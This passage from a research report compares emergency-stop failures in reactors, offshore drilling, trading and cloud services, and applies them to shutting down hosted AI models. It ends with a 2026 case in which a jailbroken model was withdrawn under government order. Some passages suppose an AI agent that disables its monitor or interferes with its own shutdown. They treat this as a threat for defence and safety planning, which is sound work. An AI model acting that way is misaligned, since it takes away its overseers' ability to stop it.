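| Whole reactor protection system, US, 1984–1998 | 3,965 real trips | 0 | Below 0.08% with 95% confidence |
| Riser shutdown valves, Norway, 2002–2025 | 34,966 tests | 469 | 1.3% |
| Blowout preventer isolation, Norway, 2002–2025 | 73,272 tests | 330 | 0.5% |
| Shear rams cutting pipe, workshop conditions | 7 tests | 2 | 29% |
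| Shear rams cutting pipe, adjusted for seabed pressure | 6 cases | 3 | 50% |

Six cases are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but they showed that the routine tests measured the wrong thing. World Oil (2019) reports that an industry database had logged more than 6,000 failures of well control equipment in three years, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of times the equipment had to work.

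### A shared cause: Salem, 1983

The reactor studies begin in 1984, a year after the best-known failure of the equipment they cover. Shortly after midnight on 25 February 1983, the water in a steam generator at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey fell too low, and the protection system sent a signal to shut down the reactor. Both breakers that should have opened stayed closed, so the reactor kept running until the operators noticed and shut it down by hand about half a minute later. The delay did no damage because the reactor was starting up and at low power.

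Each breaker had two devices that could open it: a coil that acted when it lost power, and a shunt coil that acted when energised. The automatic signal acted only on the first device, which had stuck in both breakers. The manual switch also energised the shunt coil. The plant had two breakers so that either one could stop the reactor, but they were of the same type and had both been poorly maintained in the same way.

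NRC investigators then discovered that the automatic trip had also failed three days earlier. An operator had tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment as the automatic signal. The rods went in, so everyone assumed the shutdown was normal, and the plant restarted with two defective breakers. A computer printout contained evidence of the failure, but nobody had read it closely enough.

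US plants fixed the problem cheaply by connecting the automatic signal to the shunt coil as well and improving how they maintained and tested the breakers. According to the Westinghouse study by Eide and colleagues, the Salem failures would not have occurred with that connection. The study put the failure probability of a single breaker at 0.004 using data up to 1982 and at 0.00029 using data from 1984 to 1995, about fourteen times lower. The zero failures in 3,965 trips therefore come from a system that engineers had just repaired in response to a near miss, and an industry that hasn't yet had such a near miss can't assume the same rate.

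### Hidden faults: Buncefield, 2005, and Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. At about three the next morning, the tank's level gauge stuck. The control room display showed a steady level while the tank kept filling, and the ordinary alarms didn't sound because they used the same gauge. British investigators later found that the gauge had stuck fourteen times in the previous three and a half months, roughly.

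A separate switch near the top of the tank should then have sounded an alarm and stopped the flow. The switch worked only if a padlock held its test lever in the working position, but staff had not fitted the padlock because they did not know what it was for. At around 5:30, petrol began to pour over the side of the tank, and at 6:01 the resulting cloud of vapour exploded. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody.

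The depot had both an ordinary control system and an independent stop, as the storage tank example in reliability theory requires. Both had failed before the petrol reached the top. The switch could also have passed a test and become useless minutes later, because the test procedure left it disabled once someone let go of the lever.

The blowout preventer at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico was far more elaborate. It stood 57 feet tall on the seabed, beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. According to the National Academies, its shear ram could receive the order to close in five ways:

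1. The crew could close it directly from either of two control panels.
2. The crew could start an emergency disconnect, which would also release the rig from the well.
3. Either of two control pods on the seabed could close it automatically after losing contact with the rig.
4. A mechanical trigger could close it if the upper part of the stack separated from the lower part.
5. An underwater robot could operate it.

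On the evening of 20 April 2010, oil and gas entered the well and rose past the preventer before the crew recognised the danger. The crew closed some of the other seals in the minutes before gas exploded on the rig at about 9:49 p.m. About seven minutes later, a crew member started the emergency disconnect, but the rig did not come free, probably because the explosions had cut the cables to the seabed.

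Only the automatic system remained, and investigators found faults in both of its pods. One had a flat battery, and the other had a miswired valve whose two coils worked against each other. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the accident, concluded in 2014 that the miswired pod had probably closed the ram that night anyway, because another weak battery had disabled one of the opposing coils. Other investigators thought the ram closed only two days later, when an underwater robot set off the mechanical trigger.

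Regardless of when it closed, it did not seal the well. The force of the well had buckled the drill pipe and pushed it to one side. A forensic report by the engineering company DNV, quoted in Oil Change International's *Safety of Blow Out Preventers Just Hot Air*, found that part of the pipe became trapped between the ram blocks and kept them from closing fully. Eleven workers died. Estimates of the flow ranged from 35,000 to 60,000 barrels of oil a day, according to a risk study published by BOEM, the US offshore energy agency. By the end of 2017, BP put its costs at $65.8 billion, according to POGO's *When All Hell Breaks Loose*.

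All five routes led to the same pair of blades, so the extra routes could not help if the blades could not cut the pipe. The emergency also created conditions the tests had left out. The National Academies found that operators apparently tested shear rams only with the pipe under tension, which makes it easier to cut. An explosion can drop the pipe and compress it instead. Tests also took place at the surface, without the huge pressure difference a flowing well creates across the blades.

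Afterwards, engineers recommended changes to both the equipment and the tests. BOEM's study examined the benefit of fitting two shear rams at least four feet apart, so that one joint or tool could not block both. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF had recommended two rams in 2001, nine years before the accident. *What's Next for BOPs* (Bud's Offshore Energy, 2011) summarises DNV's recommendations, which included new test procedures for the backup controls and better monitoring of the preventer's condition. A reliable warning of flat batteries would have revealed at least one fault while the crew could still fix it.

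### A stop that nobody ordered in time: Piper Alpha, 1988

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea. It shared an oil pipeline to shore with two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, and gas pipelines connected the platforms. On 6 July 1988, the crew started a pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded at about 10 p.m. The control room began an emergency shutdown, but the explosion had already started an oil fire.

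Claymore and Tartan continued to produce oil. The pressure they maintained in the shared pipeline pushed oil back towards Piper Alpha, where it fed the fire. At about 10:20 the heat burst the gas riser from Tartan, causing a huge fireball, and another gas riser failed about half an hour later. Claymore's manager knew that Piper Alpha was on fire and had working equipment to stop production on his platform. He continued production for about an hour and spent part of that time waiting for word from the company's managers in Aberdeen. The disaster killed 167 people.

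Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, criticised the managers of both neighbouring platforms for not shutting down sooner. Neither had prepared for an emergency on a connected platform. They saw only part of the situation, and a mistaken shutdown would have been expensive and hard to avoid explaining. An earlier decision might not have saved Piper Alpha, because the gas pipelines already held enough gas to burn for hours. The risers also burst on the seaward side of their shutdown valves, so closing the valves could not hold back the gas.

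Before the fire, staff had also switched the platform's fire pumps from automatic to manual to protect divers working near the water intakes. The pumps therefore did not start automatically after the explosion, and nobody could reach them to do it by hand.

Piper Alpha had two problems that Perez treats separately: the plant needed an orderly shutdown, and control was divided among several parties. The crew could shut down only their own platform, and stopping the fuel supply depended on people elsewhere also deciding to shut down.

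### A harmful stop: Chernobyl, 1986

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, operators at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear plant were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. The reactor had fallen to very low power, and the operators had withdrawn nearly all the control rods to keep it going. They began the test at 1:23:04. At 1:23:40 someone pressed the emergency button, which sent the rods into the core. Within three seconds, alarms showed power rising dangerously fast, and about ten seconds later explosions destroyed the reactor.

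Each rod had a section of graphite below the part that absorbs neutrons. When the rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with water beneath it. As the rod moved down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so for the first few seconds the emergency stop increased the reaction there. The rods needed about 18 seconds to go all the way in, and the reactor was destroyed before then.

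The International Atomic Energy Agency's expert group treated this effect as an important contributor to the accident in its revised 1992 report, INSAG-7. The reactor was already unstable for other reasons, and analysts still disagree about how much the rods contributed to the final surge. Soviet engineers had discovered the effect in 1983 while starting up a similar reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. The reactor's designers planned changes but had not made them at Chernobyl, and the operators there did not know that the shutdown button could be dangerous.

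The same button would have stopped the reactor safely if enough rods had already been partly inserted, so the safety of the stop depended on the reactor's state when someone pressed the button. After the accident, engineers redesigned the rods to remove the water beneath them and made them move faster.

### An attack on the stop: Triton, 2017

In August 2017, safety controllers shut down part of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia for no obvious reason. Investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, on a workstation that engineers used to program the controllers. The controllers, Triconex devices made by Schneider Electric, were the logic solvers in the plant's safety instrumented system. The security company FireEye published the first account that December.

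The attackers had reached the safety system through the plant's network. Each controller had a physical key that could block changes to its program, but staff had left the keys in the position that allowed changes. The attackers were therefore able to install code that would have let them alter or disable the safety functions remotely. Without those functions, a later attack on the ordinary controls could have caused an explosion or a release of toxic gas.

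A Triconex controller runs three processors side by side and compares them. The attackers made a mistake, and when their code failed a check, the controllers went to their safe state and shut the process down. The fail-safe design exposed this attack, but it would not necessarily have caught more careful intruders, because the three processors protected against one of them breaking down, not against an intruder sending the same code to all three. No public inquiry report is as full as those for the other accidents, so the account comes mainly from security companies and US legal action. In 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute that it held responsible.

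### Which failures carry over to AI

The cases overlap, since Deepwater Horizon had both hidden faults and a single point of failure that defeated every backup. Sorting them by main weakness still helps to separate problems specific to industrial equipment from those an AI company would also have.

| Failure | Industrial example | Possible AI equivalent | What depends on physical hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
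| Hidden fault | Buncefield's disabled switch | A shutdown script with an outdated list of servers | Flat batteries, stuck gauges |
| Shared cause | Salem's two stuck breakers | Two shutdown commands that use one login service | Wear, dirt, poor lubrication |
| No timely order to stop | Piper Alpha's neighbours | Several hosts, each waiting for the developer or for each other | Oil and gas left in the pipelines |
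| Harmful stop | Chernobyl's control rods | Cutting off an AI system that is running equipment | Heat, pressure and nuclear reactions |
| Attack on the stop | Triton | An intruder or agent that disables the monitor | A physical key that blocks remote changes |

Failures with a shared cause may be worse in software than in reactor hardware, because a mistake in a shutdown program usually gives no warning before every copy fails. In the NRC's study of Combustion Engineering reactors, about 80% of the common-cause failures across all US reactor protection systems came from normal wear or equipment drifting out of its specified range. Design and manufacturing causes contributed 7%, and human errors 6%. Most of these failures left the equipment degraded but still partly working, so staff had time to find the problem.

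AI companies can test for hidden faults more easily than drilling companies can. Cutting a drill pipe under realistic conditions is expensive and destroys the pipe, while a host can disconnect a working server and reconnect it minutes later. As with the shear rams, though, test conditions matter, because a test during a quiet hour won't show whether staff can reach the controls during a network outage or a cyberattack. A simpler precaution, drawn from Buncefield, is to confirm after each test that the shutdown mechanism is ready for use again.

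The delay at Piper Alpha arose from who knew what and who felt entitled to act, and similar delays could arise between an AI model's developer and the companies that host it. They could agree in advance that each host will stop the model on a specified signal without waiting for further approval. This would cause more spurious stops, so the parties would have to decide beforehand who bears their cost.

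Of these accidents, Chernobyl applies least directly to AI systems, because switching off a chatbot doesn't make anything in the data centre overheat or explode. It becomes relevant when an AI system controls a plant, a vehicle or a power grid, or has set tasks to start if it stops responding. Operators of such systems would need to test shutdown in unusual states as well as normal ones, since Chernobyl's shutdown button was dangerous only in a state that its designers had not expected operators to reach.

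Of these industrial failures, attacks on the shutdown mechanism are the most relevant to AI, and an AI system, unlike a refinery, could interfere with its own shutdown. The attackers at the Saudi plant had to break in from outside and learn how the safety system worked, whereas an AI agent may already be inside the network with permission to read code and change settings. One countermeasure, similar to the key on the Triconex controller, is to keep at least one means of stopping the system where no program can alter it, such as a manual power switch in the data centre. As with the key, this would work only if operators kept the switch in the right position.

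### What the low failure rates took

People have made emergency stops in reactors extremely reliable. Doing so required fail-safe equipment, frequent testing, compulsory reporting and design changes after near misses.

At Westinghouse plants, staff tested the breakers and the logic that operates them every month, alternating between the two channels. Over 544 reactor-years, this amounted to about 3,262 tests of the complete pair of channels, on top of the 1,845 real trips. Staff also tested the measuring channels every three months and calibrated the sensors every 18 months. Plants had to report any failure that made the protection system inoperable, even if no accident followed, and a separate database collected failures of single parts. Researchers could therefore see problems developing across dozens of plants. The annual number of separate component failures fell from a peak of 81 to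 38 by 1995, and common-cause events fell from 23 in 1986 to 5 in 1994.

General Electric plants tested a tenth of their control rods every four months. Eide and colleagues believe this helped staff catch gradual faults, including an unsuitable material in the valves that start a scram, before they disabled the whole system. In 1980, at Browns Ferry, a General Electric plant in Alabama, 76 of 185 rods failed to insert fully because the pipes that receive water from the rod drives had not drained. By 1995, after plants had dealt with the problem, it contributed less than 1% of the estimated risk.

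An AI host could copy the General Electric schedule by shutting down a different tenth of its live servers every few weeks while the others handle the traffic. Over a full cycle, it would test every server and find any servers missing from its list. The host would still need to test a full shutdown separately, because some faults appear only when the last working copy goes offline.

Operators could also trip the reactor by hand. In the Westinghouse model, including this option reduced the PFD by about 75%, because the manual signal bypassed the two vulnerable electronic cards. The reduction was about 55% at General Electric plants, where the operator's signal still depended on the same valves, and only 13% in one group of Combustion Engineering plants. These figures assume that the operator fails once in a hundred demands. That rate is plausible for a trained person with clear alarms and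 a written rule, but it would be optimistic for an executive deciding whether to withdraw a profitable AI model on ambiguous evidence.

Even in this industry, some backups were missing from the failure data. General Electric reactors have extra valves that can start a scram if the main ones fail, and the model's risk estimate was lower because of them. Plants did not classify these valves as safety equipment, so the national database had no failure records for them. Eide and colleagues had to assume how often plants tested the valves and how often they failed, and recommended checking those assumptions.

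## Software post-mortems: emergency stops in trading and cloud services

A company that hosts an AI model usually stops it with software, by changing a setting or running a command. Trading firms and cloud companies stop their systems the same way. After a serious failure, many of them publish a post-mortem, which explains what went wrong and how staff fixed it. Regulators sometimes publish their own findings.

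### Knight Capital, 2012: no procedure for stopping

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On 1 August 2012, the router traded out of control for about 45 minutes.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to Power Peg, a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the router, which disabled this stop. Nobody noticed, because Knight did not retest Power Peg and nobody was using it.

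In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused an order marker that had once switched Power Peg on. The seven updated servers handled the marked orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg.

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, at about 1,500 a second.

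Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up as soon as trading began. The account that held them had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for the router.

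Staff also had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The router kept trading while they looked for the cause. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still held Power Peg, so new orders started Power Peg there too.

By the end, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short about $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, an average of over $10 million per minute of faulty trading.

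Disconnecting the router first would have limited the loss without anyone having to understand the fault. Reverting to the previous version is a common software fix, but it works only if the new version caused the fault. An AI company that replaces a misbehaving model with its predecessor takes the same risk, since the fault may lie in the agent's tools or instructions.

### Google Cloud, 2025: a red button that worked

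Google Cloud rents computing power and software, including AI models, to other organisations. Its Service Control program checks that each request comes from an authorised customer who has not exceeded a quota. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) reproduces Google's report on how this program failed worldwide on 12 June 2025.

Two weeks earlier, Google had added a new quota check, releasing it region by region to catch problems. The gradual release did not expose the fault because the faulty code ran only after a particular kind of policy change. Engineers had included a "red button" that could switch off that one check.

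At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, an automated update put a policy with blank fields into Google's databases, which copied it worldwide within seconds. Service Control's new code could not handle the blank fields, so the service crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region.

Engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The red button was ready to send out after about 25 minutes and had reached every region by minute 40. Even though the switch had been built in advance, the stop took full effect about half an hour after engineers found the cause. Google did not explain why it took 15 minutes to get the button ready after the cause was found.

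Switching off the check did not restore the service immediately. In us-central1, one of the larger regions, many Service Control tasks restarted together and overloaded the database they all read from. Google calls this a herd effect. Engineers usually prevent it by making each program wait a random time before retrying, and longer after each failure, but Service Control did not do this. Staff limited how many tasks could start and sent some requests to other databases. Full recovery in us-central1 took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. Vertex AI Online Prediction, which customers use to run AI models, was the last product to recover, about seven and a half hours after the first crashes.

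Google has since promised to make Service Control "fail open", meaning that requests will go through if a check breaks. This makes sense for preventing outages, but if an AI host uses the same kind of check to block a dangerous customer or a withdrawn model, failing open would let through the requests the host wanted to stop.

### Cloudflare, 2025: a kill switch that caused an outage

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites. On 5 December 2025, its engineers were adjusting its firewall to protect customers from a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the adjustment, and nobody needed it at the time, so the engineers switched it off.

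Cloudflare staff used a kill switch that disables individual firewall rules. They followed the standard procedure and had used the switch several times in earlier incidents (Cloudflare, 2025). But they had never used it on a rule with the action "execute", which tells the firewall to run a second set of rules and collect the results.

The switch correctly skipped the rule, but a later piece of code still tried to read the rule's results, which did not exist, and produced an error. The bug had been there for years. Every request that triggered it failed, which affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

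The faulty change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network within a minute. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They began to reverse the change at 09:11 through the same fast distribution system that had spread it, and all traffic was back to normal by 09:12.

The earlier successes involved other types of rule, so they were little evidence that the switch would work on an "execute" rule. A single test on an "execute" rule would probably have exposed the bug, which more tests on ordinary rules would have missed. Similarly, a company that hosts AI models may have withdrawn several chat models smoothly without ever testing the withdrawal of one that its other products depend on.

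Less than three weeks before its outage on 5 December 2025, Cloudflare had promised to add more global kill switches after a longer outage on 18 November, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025). Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) strongly favours such switches because operators need ways to change a system when it behaves unexpectedly, but warns that they bring risks of their own.

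### Facebook, 2021: engineers cut off from the controls

On 4 October 2021, a routine maintenance command disconnected Facebook's backbone, the private network that links its data centres. The command was meant to assess the network's capacity. Facebook had a tool that audited such commands, but a bug kept the tool from blocking this one (Facebook, 2021).

An automatic safeguard then made the problem worse. Facebook's DNS servers translate names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A DNS server that loses contact with the data centres stops announcing its address to the internet, because its connection is probably faulty. This works well when one location has a problem, since users can reach another. But the whole backbone was down, so the servers at every location stopped announcing their addresses at once.

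The keep-alive signal that Nitzberg described for AI chips could fail in a similar way. If a network fault blocked the signal everywhere, every chip that needed it would stop.

According to *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026), Cloudflare noticed a surge of routing changes from Facebook at about 15:40 UTC and opened its own incident at 15:51. By 15:58, Facebook had stopped announcing the routes to its DNS servers. The servers were still running, but the rest of the internet could not reach them. An AI host that cuts its outside connections could likewise make a model unreachable from outside while programs inside the data centre continue to use it.

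Facebook's engineers could not connect remotely because both the normal network and the separate emergency connection were down. Many of their diagnostic tools had also failed because they needed DNS. The company sent people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down and the equipment was, by design, hard to modify. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, a talk by a Meta engineer (Richard, 2022).

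Facebook defended its strict security, arguing that better everyday protection was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. AI developers face the same trade-off. They restrict access to their servers to prevent theft of model weights, which leaves fewer people able to stop the machines when the usual controls fail.

Restarting was also risky because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return could have overloaded electrical systems and caused new crashes. Facebook brought services back gradually, drawing on "storm" drills in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. No drill had simulated losing the entire backbone, but the practice at restarting still helped.

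### Where the time went

In the Knight and Google cases, staff needed to stop faulty software. At Cloudflare and Facebook, they needed to reverse an unintended shutdown. Times in the table run from the start of each failure unless marked otherwise:

| Case | Detection | Decision | Execution | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Warning emails began 89 minutes before trading; staff saw positions at the opening | No rule on when to disconnect | One repair spread the fault; orders stopped after about 45 minutes | Loss of over $460 million on the unwanted positions |
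| Google Cloud | Within 2 minutes | Cause found and red button chosen within 10 minutes | Button ready at 25 minutes, rollout complete by 40 | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes in us-central1; last product after 7.5 hours |
| Cloudflare | 3 minutes | Some time before minute 24; exact time unpublished | Reversal took 1 minute | Complete at 25 minutes |
| Facebook | Internal time unpublished; Cloudflare opened an incident 11 minutes after the first surge | Sent engineers to the sites; time unpublished | Slow access to buildings and equipment | Gradual restart; about 6 hours in total |

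At Cloudflare, the reversal took one minute out of 25, and staff needed most of the rest to find the problem and reach the controls. In *Code Orange* (2025), its plan for preventing further outages, Cloudflare acknowledged that its own security systems had kept staff from the tools they needed in both the November and December outages. Some internal systems also depended on others that had failed.

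In November, many customers also could not log in to change their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare service that was down. Google's public status page failed along with its other services, so the company posted its first notice about an hour late. Some customers also ran their monitoring on Google Cloud, so they got no warning and could not see the damage clearly.

AI companies could also come to depend on the model they need to shut down. If engineers use it to write code, review changes and analyse incidents, shutting it down takes away tools they may need to complete the shutdown. They would need another model or a procedure that people can carry out unaided.

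Cloudflare has since built backup access routes for 18 key services, according to its *Code Orange Fail Small complete*. Previously, only a handful of people had emergency access, and only to a few tools. More than 200 staff practised using the new routes on 7 April 2026. The drill took place under controlled conditions, and a real outage could still disable something staff had assumed would work.

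The company also now rolls out most configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if problems appear. It can do the same for switches like the one that failed in December. A gradual rollout would have limited that outage, but it also means an emergency stop takes longer to reach every server. An AI host might therefore also want a faster route for emergencies, which it would have to test especially carefully because a mistake would reach every server before anyone could catch it.

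### Kill functions in trading rules

When Knight's router failed, the SEC's market access rule already required brokers to have controls that prevent erroneous orders, review them regularly and have the chief executive certify them every year. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule, but they had mostly listed the controls it already had and checked that these worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

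*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue. Firms must also know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, and compliance staff must always be able to contact someone with access to the kill function.

Cancelling unexecuted orders would have done little for Knight, because it cannot undo completed trades. The regulation also requires a trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on, which fits Knight's case better. Monitoring systems must also raise alerts within five seconds.

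Firms must be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and they must test these arrangements every year. Annual stress tests check whether the kill function and other controls can cope with heavy traffic, including twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. Firms must also test periodically whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

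The stress tests must not affect the live trading system. This protects the market, but a separate test system can differ from the live one. A test copy with the correct software on all eight servers would have passed even though one of Knight's live servers still had the old code.

In February 2026, the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, published non-binding guidance on these rules. ESMA (2026) suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm after changing the logic of its kill switch. Firms that use another company's algorithm should be able to suspend it without that company's consent. An AI deployer could likewise make sure it can disconnect an agent without waiting for the model's developer.

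Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, examined ten algorithmic trading firms for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). It found that most understood their obligations but that there were shortcomings in governance, testing and deployment, according to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*.

A kill function is easier to define for trading than for AI agents. In trading, it has to cancel unexecuted orders on a known set of venues, and the firm has to record who sent each order. The work an agent leaves behind at other organisations usually has no such record.

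### What post-mortems leave out

Companies seldom write up an emergency stop that worked without trouble, which makes failure rates hard to estimate from post-mortems. Cloudflare mentioned earlier uses of its kill switch but not how many there had been. Its account is consistent with one failure in five uses, which would suggest a very unreliable switch, or one in five hundred, which would suggest a fairly good one. In industrial proof tests, operators record successes as well as failures, so the total is known. Under ESMA's guidance, trading firms should count how often their pre-trade controls trigger, which would provide part of the equivalent total for trading.

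Published cases therefore probably overstate how often stops fail. They may also leave out smaller failures, such as a stop that took an hour instead of a minute but caused no visible outage.

Companies also choose what to explain. In Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025), the blogger wondered why Google had given the new check a red button but not a feature flag, a switch for turning a feature on gradually. Google's report explained neither this choice nor how the red button worked. When Communications of the ACM asked Facebook about the faulty audit tool, the company said it had nothing to add to its blog post.

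Regulators can demand more information, but they collect it for their own purposes. The SEC was investigating whether Knight had broken the market access rule, so its order describes the missing controls in detail but does not explain how staff finally stopped the router. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

In all four cases, the failure was obvious within minutes and the company was losing money or customers, so managers had a strong incentive to end it quickly. Their response times are therefore a poor guide to how long a company would take to withdraw a popular AI model on uncertain evidence.

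## Hosted AI models that were withdrawn, and withdrawals that were delayed or reversed

In June 2026, US officials called Anthropic's newest model a security threat. Anthropic disputed the evidence but had to decide whether to withdraw the model, and by that night it was offline worldwide. Users, cloud companies and reporters recorded the times in unusual detail, so the hours spent deciding can be separated from the hours spent shutting the model down. OpenAI and the US government have found it harder to give up models that people already relied on.

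### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, while only a small number of trusted partners could use the less restricted Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round some of its safeguards (a jailbreak). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about it, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

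The two sides give conflicting accounts of Friday's calls. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a senior White House official said export controls were a last resort after "begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged or asked, and that there was "just a declared 90 minute deadline".

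Officials and Anthropic also disagree about how hard it was to reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Officials said he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false". The person close to Anthropic said officials first asked for him around noon and he was on the phone within 75 minutes, and that the company offered other senior leaders in the meantime. Even by that account, reaching the person who could decide may have taken almost as long as the 90 minutes Anthropic then had to act.

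According to Politico, Amodei argued that the bypass was too specific to pose the same risk as a general one. He asked for more time and information but did not agree to pull the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the written directive. It reached the company at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic complied under protest.

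Outsiders documented the rest of the evening. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) preserves the notice on Anthropic's status page, and Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) preserves one from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a one-word greeting about once a minute until the model stopped responding, and he published the log (Willison, 2026).

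| Eastern Time, 12 June | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About noon | Officials first ask for Amodei | Person close to Anthropic, in Politico |
| 1:00 p.m. | Government demands that both models come down within 90 minutes | Anthropic source, in Axios |
| 5:21 p.m. | Written directive arrives | Anthropic |
| 8:50 p.m. | Status page announces the suspension | IsDown |
| 9:01 p.m. | Fable 5 still works in Anthropic's own apps | Willison |
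| 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | Pingoru |
| 9:59 p.m. | API requests begin to fail, a minute after the last success | Willison |

The government issued a written order most of a day after Jassy's warning. Anthropic logged the cut-off 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order. It announced nothing for the first three and a half of those hours, and probably spent part of that time working out what the order required. These times don't show when engineers began switching the models off, so the switching could have taken minutes or hours.

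The stop came nine hours after the 1 p.m. call, six times the 90 minutes the government had reportedly allowed. The switch worked, but the decision to use it came late, at least if the officials were right about the danger. A faster switch would have helped little, because the 90 minutes had run out almost three hours before the directive arrived.

Willison could still use the API for 69 minutes after the status page announced the suspension, so anyone who relied on the notice would have wrongly thought the suspension was complete. His script was a better check because it tested the service from outside, but it covered only one account and one way of reaching the model. Other users may have lost access earlier or later.

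The withdrawal is good evidence that a developer can stop a model on its own service within hours of a legal order, though a single success rules out only a very high failure rate. It is weaker evidence that a developer would stop a model voluntarily, since Anthropic kept the model running through an afternoon of requests or demands and withdrew it only after a directive that carried penalties. Fable 5 was also easy to withdraw, because it was three days old, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic did not have to overcome any resistance from the model.

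### Partner clouds and resellers

Customers could also reach Fable 5 through other companies. The suspension AWS announced applied to all users in all regions and did not affect Anthropic's other models. GitHub (2026), which offers several companies' models in its Copilot coding assistant, suspended Fable 5 across all Copilot products the same day. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* announced a suspension on its service for passing customers' requests to many AI models, and added that Vercel did not know if or when access would return.

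The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that AWS, Microsoft's Foundry and Copilot all lost the model at the same time. The notices support only that this happened on the same evening, because they give the time of an announcement or just a date. AWS may have finished withdrawing the model before Anthropic did, because it published its notice 33 minutes before Willison's access to Anthropic's API ended.

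These partners all cooperated, and each had reason to, because the directive came from its own government. Customers further down the chain had less certainty. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told clients to check whether any supplier could keep sending their requests to a suspended model unless the client acted to prevent it. It also advised them to record when access ended and which model, if any, replaced the suspended one. A company that buys a sales tool or a coding environment may not know which model answers its requests, and would then have to ask the supplier to confirm that the suspended model was no longer in use.

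### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The directive barred access by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Herrera and Nolan report that it also covered any user abroad. They explain that US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough, because a French engineer in California, for example, would still have had access.

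The June order took effect immediately and depended on each person's nationality, which Anthropic had never collected and could not reliably verify in real time. The company could act much more narrowly when it already knew who the customer was. Some weeks before the order, at the government's request, it had revoked one global telecom company's access to Mythos, according to a source quoted in Axios' *They screwed us*.

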